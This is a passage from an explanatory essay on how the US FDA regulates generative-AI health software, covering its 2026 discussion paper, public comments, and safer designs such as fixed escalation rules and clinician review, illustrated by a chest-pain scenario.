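The exclusion depends on the user being able to review each recommendation. A patient usually can't, even with more disclosure. Suppose the maker of the mammogram software added everything the FDA found missing, so that the version for clinicians was no longer a device. A version that sent the same follow-up options and explanations to patients' phones would still be a device.

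The rule depends on whether the user has a professional licence. A physical therapist therefore counts as a professional, while someone who has managed their own diabetes for 30 years doesn't, even though they may know far more about insulin. This is crude, but at least workable, because a maker can't find out how much each customer knows.

### How consumer products avoid FDA review

Most health software for consumers never goes through FDA review. There are tens of thousands of mental health apps alone. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, companies sell most such products as wellness apps that the agency has neither reviewed nor authorised.

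Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with a disease or condition isn't a medical device, so it avoids FDA review. A separate FDA policy covers low-risk wellness products. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their data. Dexcom told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. By contrast, a program that analyses continuous glucose readings to catch low blood sugar is a device. Both products may use much the same data, so a lot depends on what the maker says the output is for.

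The FDA also uses enforcement discretion for some patient software, and concentrates on functions that could endanger a patient if they failed.

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and tells people not to use it as a doctor can argue that it has no such intention. A disclaimer may therefore help the company's legal position even if it does little for users.

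MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not then fall under the FDA's purview. The US Department of Health and Human Services told the site that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. If so, none of the large chatbots had FDA authorisation to give medical advice. That would include ChatGPT Health, although the argument that chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview because they are general-purpose applies less well to a service for health questions than to ordinary ChatGPT.

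The department's statement may have one partial exception. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that in December 2025 the agency cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department didn't count it.

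An FDA pilot called TEMPO also lets some companies reach patients without first getting authorisation, while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

A patient can't tell by looking at an app which of these rules applies to it. The FDA acknowledges that the mixture of medical devices and wellness apps has confused users. Someone who finds an app that deals with depression might reasonably assume a regulator has tested it.

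### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and it does not change policy or set expectations for the evidence in a company's application. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

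Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

The FDA outlines a grid for rating the risk of each software function. One axis is what the software does, in four steps:

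- It gives non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- It gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a professional's supervision.
- It takes action by itself.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. A small version of the grid can hold four of the FDA's examples, which come from Innolitics and from a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

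| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information that directs an action | Recommends hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Autonomous action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

If a physician had to approve the antibiotics, that function would move back one step, to supervised action.

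The grid is useful because software that only gives advice can still be dangerous. A mistake in advice about chest pain could kill someone, while a program that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts on its own with less at stake. The grid doesn't show which of the two needs more evidence. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much scrutiny software in each part of the grid would get, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices.

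The FDA also doesn't specify which generative AI functions are devices. It might therefore apply the grid to a small company's chest-pain app but not to a general chatbot that answers the same question for millions of people.

### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

According to Innolitics, the FDA's position in the paper is that adding the disclaimer "talk to your doctor" to an output that directs an action doesn't make it less directive. This seems right. If a chatbot tells a man to double his insulin tonight and then to talk to his doctor, he still has an instruction for tonight, when the doctor's office is closed.

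A disclaimer and a referral may both mention a doctor, but in a referral, contacting the doctor is the advice. For example, "Don't change your dose before you call your clinic, and call today because your readings have been low" gives the user a reason and a deadline, and the developer can test whether people follow it. A disclaimer at the bottom of every answer doesn't help users identify which answers are doubtful.

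The FDA also recognises that advice can be more or less directive, and can become more directive as a conversation goes on. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what causes high blood pressure, then whether her own reading is high, then whether her pills could explain her dizziness, and finally whether she can skip tonight's pill. The first answer is general information and the last is a treatment instruction, but no single message marks the change. The agency is therefore considering how to assess whole, realistic conversations, since a developer who tested each question separately could miss the problem, even with a thousand questions.

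### Whether patient tools are riskier

The FDA is considering whether a function for patients carries more risk than the same function for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency connects this question with the independent review required by the decision-support exclusion, and raises a similar question about general practitioners who use a tool meant for specialists. The experiments on lay users support the concern, since people could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones.

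According to Innolitics, the FDA might rate patient tools higher on the axis for consequences. This is a slightly odd place to put the difference, because a missed heart attack is equally serious whether the wrong advice went to a patient or a nurse. Who receives the advice instead affects the chance that someone notices the mistake in time.

FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability. In that comparison, the activity axis roughly represents probability, because software that acts more independently gives people fewer chances to stop an error. Advice that someone will follow unchecked therefore belongs close to autonomous action. It may be riskier than an action supervised by a competent clinician, although it comes lower in the FDA's order of steps.

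Moving patient tools along either axis would raise their rating, so the choice of axis may not affect how much evidence a company needs. But it could affect how the company can lower the rating. Having a clinician check the advice makes an error less likely to reach the patient, but no less serious if it does.

### Responses in October and November

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but objects to presuming that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It would instead judge risk by how the output leads to medical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first and how urgent the matter is. For instance, a tool that prepares information for a future appointment carries much less risk than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

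This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it doesn't help most consumer chatbots. Nobody qualified reviews a chatbot's answer before a person alone with chest pain at night acts on it, so the advice would count as risky under the Chamber's own test. The FDA could presume that patient tools are riskier and let makers rebut this by showing that a clinician sees the output before anyone acts on it. That would give much the same results as the Chamber's test, but the company would bear the burden of proof.

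The Chamber agrees with the FDA about disclaimers, but wants clear criteria and worked examples for what makes advice directive. It warns that without these, makers may describe similar products differently and design around the regulatory boundaries instead of the actual risks. Under the existing rules, a maker can already gain a lot by describing its product as wellness software.

The medical provider groups in Vaidya's report focused on responsibility, arguing that technology companies should be accountable for their products. This argument is stronger when a patient uses the software alone, because no clinician could share the blame with the maker.

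*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also asked for manufacturer accountability. The group wants federal and state regulators to run joint "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed, much as Utah does. It also supports plans that let the FDA approve certain future updates in advance. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

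*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), published in November, reports that patients and device companies also commented. They had disagreed when the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in real use. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices were sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules.

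Some critics would go well beyond the discussion paper. In September, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. This would address the biggest gap, because people ask general chatbots about their symptoms regardless of the terms of service. The difficulty is that almost any chatbot can answer a medical question. A narrower rule might cover only what a chatbot does once a user describes symptoms or asks about treatment.

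### Designs that don't depend on the user

A developer doesn't have to wait for the FDA to make a product that is reasonably safe for someone who checks nothing.

The simplest way to limit mistakes is to restrict what the software can do. Nolla's acne service can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits how serious its mistakes can be. UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation, but its treatment rules come from a fixed protocol.

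It is harder to keep software within a narrow scope in a conversation than on a form. According to Innolitics, the tests that the FDA describes include attempts to draw software outside its scope through trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long exchange. Refusing too much also counts as a failure in these tests. A narrow tool still needs to recognise emergencies outside its subject, since "I can only help with acne" is a poor answer to someone who mentions chest pain.

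Asking lay users questions before giving advice helps because they often leave out the most important symptom. The FDA has proposed testing whether software asks suitable follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too soon. But answering questions also seems to make people less inclined to check the advice they get, so the safety of this design depends on how good that advice is.

#### Sending too many or too few people to care

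Rules for escalation tell the software when to send someone to a doctor or an emergency department. A developer has to test them for errors in both directions. Suppose 10,000 people ask about chest pain and 200 of them need emergency care:

| | Cautious system | Less cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 198 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 20 |
| Other people sent to emergency care | 3,920 of 9,800 | 980 of 9,800 |

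The cautious system catches 18 more emergencies and causes 2,940 more unnecessary visits, or about 163 for each extra emergency. Many people would accept that ratio for chest pain, but for a complaint that is rarely dangerous, that many unnecessary visits could fill waiting rooms and delay care for others.

A system that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so it would look perfect if its developer reported only missed emergencies. Users would probably learn to ignore it, as clinicians do with alerts that are usually wrong. Both the FDA and the Chamber treat unnecessary escalation as a harm.

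#### A clinician behind the system

Having a clinician check the advice brings back a reviewer with the right training, but also the workload and overreliance problems of any review. If a service has 10,000 conversations a day and a clinician spends three minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 clinicians on eight-hour shifts. If clinicians review only the tenth of conversations where the software's confidence is lowest, seven clinicians are enough, but they miss any mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

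The clinician must also be able to respond in time. Review the next morning is soon enough for a rash, but a heart attack needs immediate care, so the software should refer clear emergencies to an ambulance service without waiting for anyone's approval. According to the FDA's briefing on mental health devices, a patient's own clinician may also not know how to monitor such software, or may not be involved in its use at all.

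#### Testing the whole product

If users won't catch errors, the maker has to show that there are few enough of them. The FDA suggests testing generative AI somewhat as medicine tests physicians, with standard tests first and then evidence from more realistic use. That evidence could come from past patients' data, or from running the software alongside normal care while hiding its output. It could also come from conversations with actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases or a clinical study, though the FDA doesn't expect every product to need a new study.

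The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not just the underlying model, according to the paper's wording quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. That is sensible, because the same model can behave quite differently with other instructions or a different screen.

For lay users, however, the result also depends on the person. The models in the Oxford experiment did well with complete cases and much worse with real people. Trained actors may mention symptoms that a frightened patient would forget, so a test with actors could still be too easy. The most informative test would give the finished product to untrained people and record what they decide to do.

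Such a test must also include enough emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of them, a developer would need to test it on about 300 emergencies without a single miss.

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but a chatbot company usually sees the conversation and not what happened to the patient. Someone who takes an antacid for a heart attack may never report the mistake. More monitoring can therefore replace early evidence better when a clinic follows the patients than when an app loses contact with them.

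### One chest-pain conversation, two designs

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a burning feeling in his chest at 11 at night and asks what he can take for heartburn. He doesn't mention that the feeling began while he was carrying boxes upstairs, that it spreads to his jaw, or that he is sweating.

The first design is a general chatbot that answers at once. It names two antacids, suggests raising the head of the bed and tells him to talk to his doctor if the problem continues. Each suggestion would be reasonable if he had heartburn. He takes an antacid, decides to call the doctor in the morning and goes to bed.

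Under the FDA's grid, this answer could count as non-directive information about antacids. But it is based on the man's own diagnosis, so in effect it directs him to stay at home. If anything, the disclaimer makes this worse, because it suggests that seeing a doctor can wait. He could check every statement about antacids and find nothing wrong.

The second design handles only chest pain. Before it discusses any cause, it asks whether the feeling spreads to the arm, jaw or back, whether he is sweating or short of breath, and whether it started during effort. He reports the jaw pain and the sweating. Following a fixed rule, the system then stops asking questions and tells him to call an ambulance now. The language model may put the questions into plain words, but it can't override the rule.

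Now suppose a 30-year-old woman uses the same service. For years she has had the same burning after spicy meals, only when she lies down, and she has none of the warning signs. A system that sends her to hospital has also failed. The service could connect her with a nurse within 15 minutes, and the nurse could suggest an antacid and tell her which changes should make her call an ambulance.

The second design can still fail if the man doesn't report the sweating because he thinks the room is hot, or if he calls the feeling in his jaw a toothache. The developer can find such problems by testing the questions on ordinary people, and can then change the wording. Neither patient has to judge whether a medical argument is sound.

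Under US rules, though, the second service would almost certainly count as a medical device, because it gives patients recommendations about a specific medical problem, while the general chatbot may stay outside the FDA's oversight. The company with the safer design would then have to prove more to regulators. This is a strong reason to regulate software by what it does with a patient's symptoms, and not only by what its maker says it is for.

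### Should advice that a user can't check count as a decision?

A system isn't advisory if the clinician overseeing it approves every recommendation unread. A patient who takes an insulin dose because an app calculated it adds no more judgment than that clinician. Yet the simplest test wouldn't count the insulin dose or the chest-pain advice as a decision, because nothing happens unless the patient acts.

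The formula for accuracy after review supports the same conclusion. Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time, and users replace 5% of the wrong advice with a right choice and 10% of the right advice with a wrong one. Their review would lower accuracy from 95% to about 86%, so the maker would be wrong to count it as a safeguard.

There are good arguments against treating an app's medical advice as a decision about the patient. Patients are judging their own treatment, not checking someone else's as a hospital employee would, and people are entitled to take risks with their own health. They can also ignore the app or ask a friend. Books and websites have always given medical advice that readers couldn't check, and it would be strange to treat every health article as a decision about its readers.

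However, AI can tell a particular person with particular symptoms to stay at home, which a health article doesn't do. The more closely advice fits the person, and the more firmly it directs them, the weaker the comparison with a book becomes. A person can also have the right to refuse advice and still be unable to spot the error in it.

It therefore seems best to treat the part of the advice that the user can't check as a decision, at least where a mistake could do serious harm. The maker would have to show that the software is accurate enough to follow without question, and couldn't count a disclaimer or the user's freedom to refuse as protection. For the insulin calculator, this would mean testing each dose as if it were given automatically. The output can still count as advice where a clinician reviews it before anyone acts on it, or where the choice depends mainly on what the patient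 wants.
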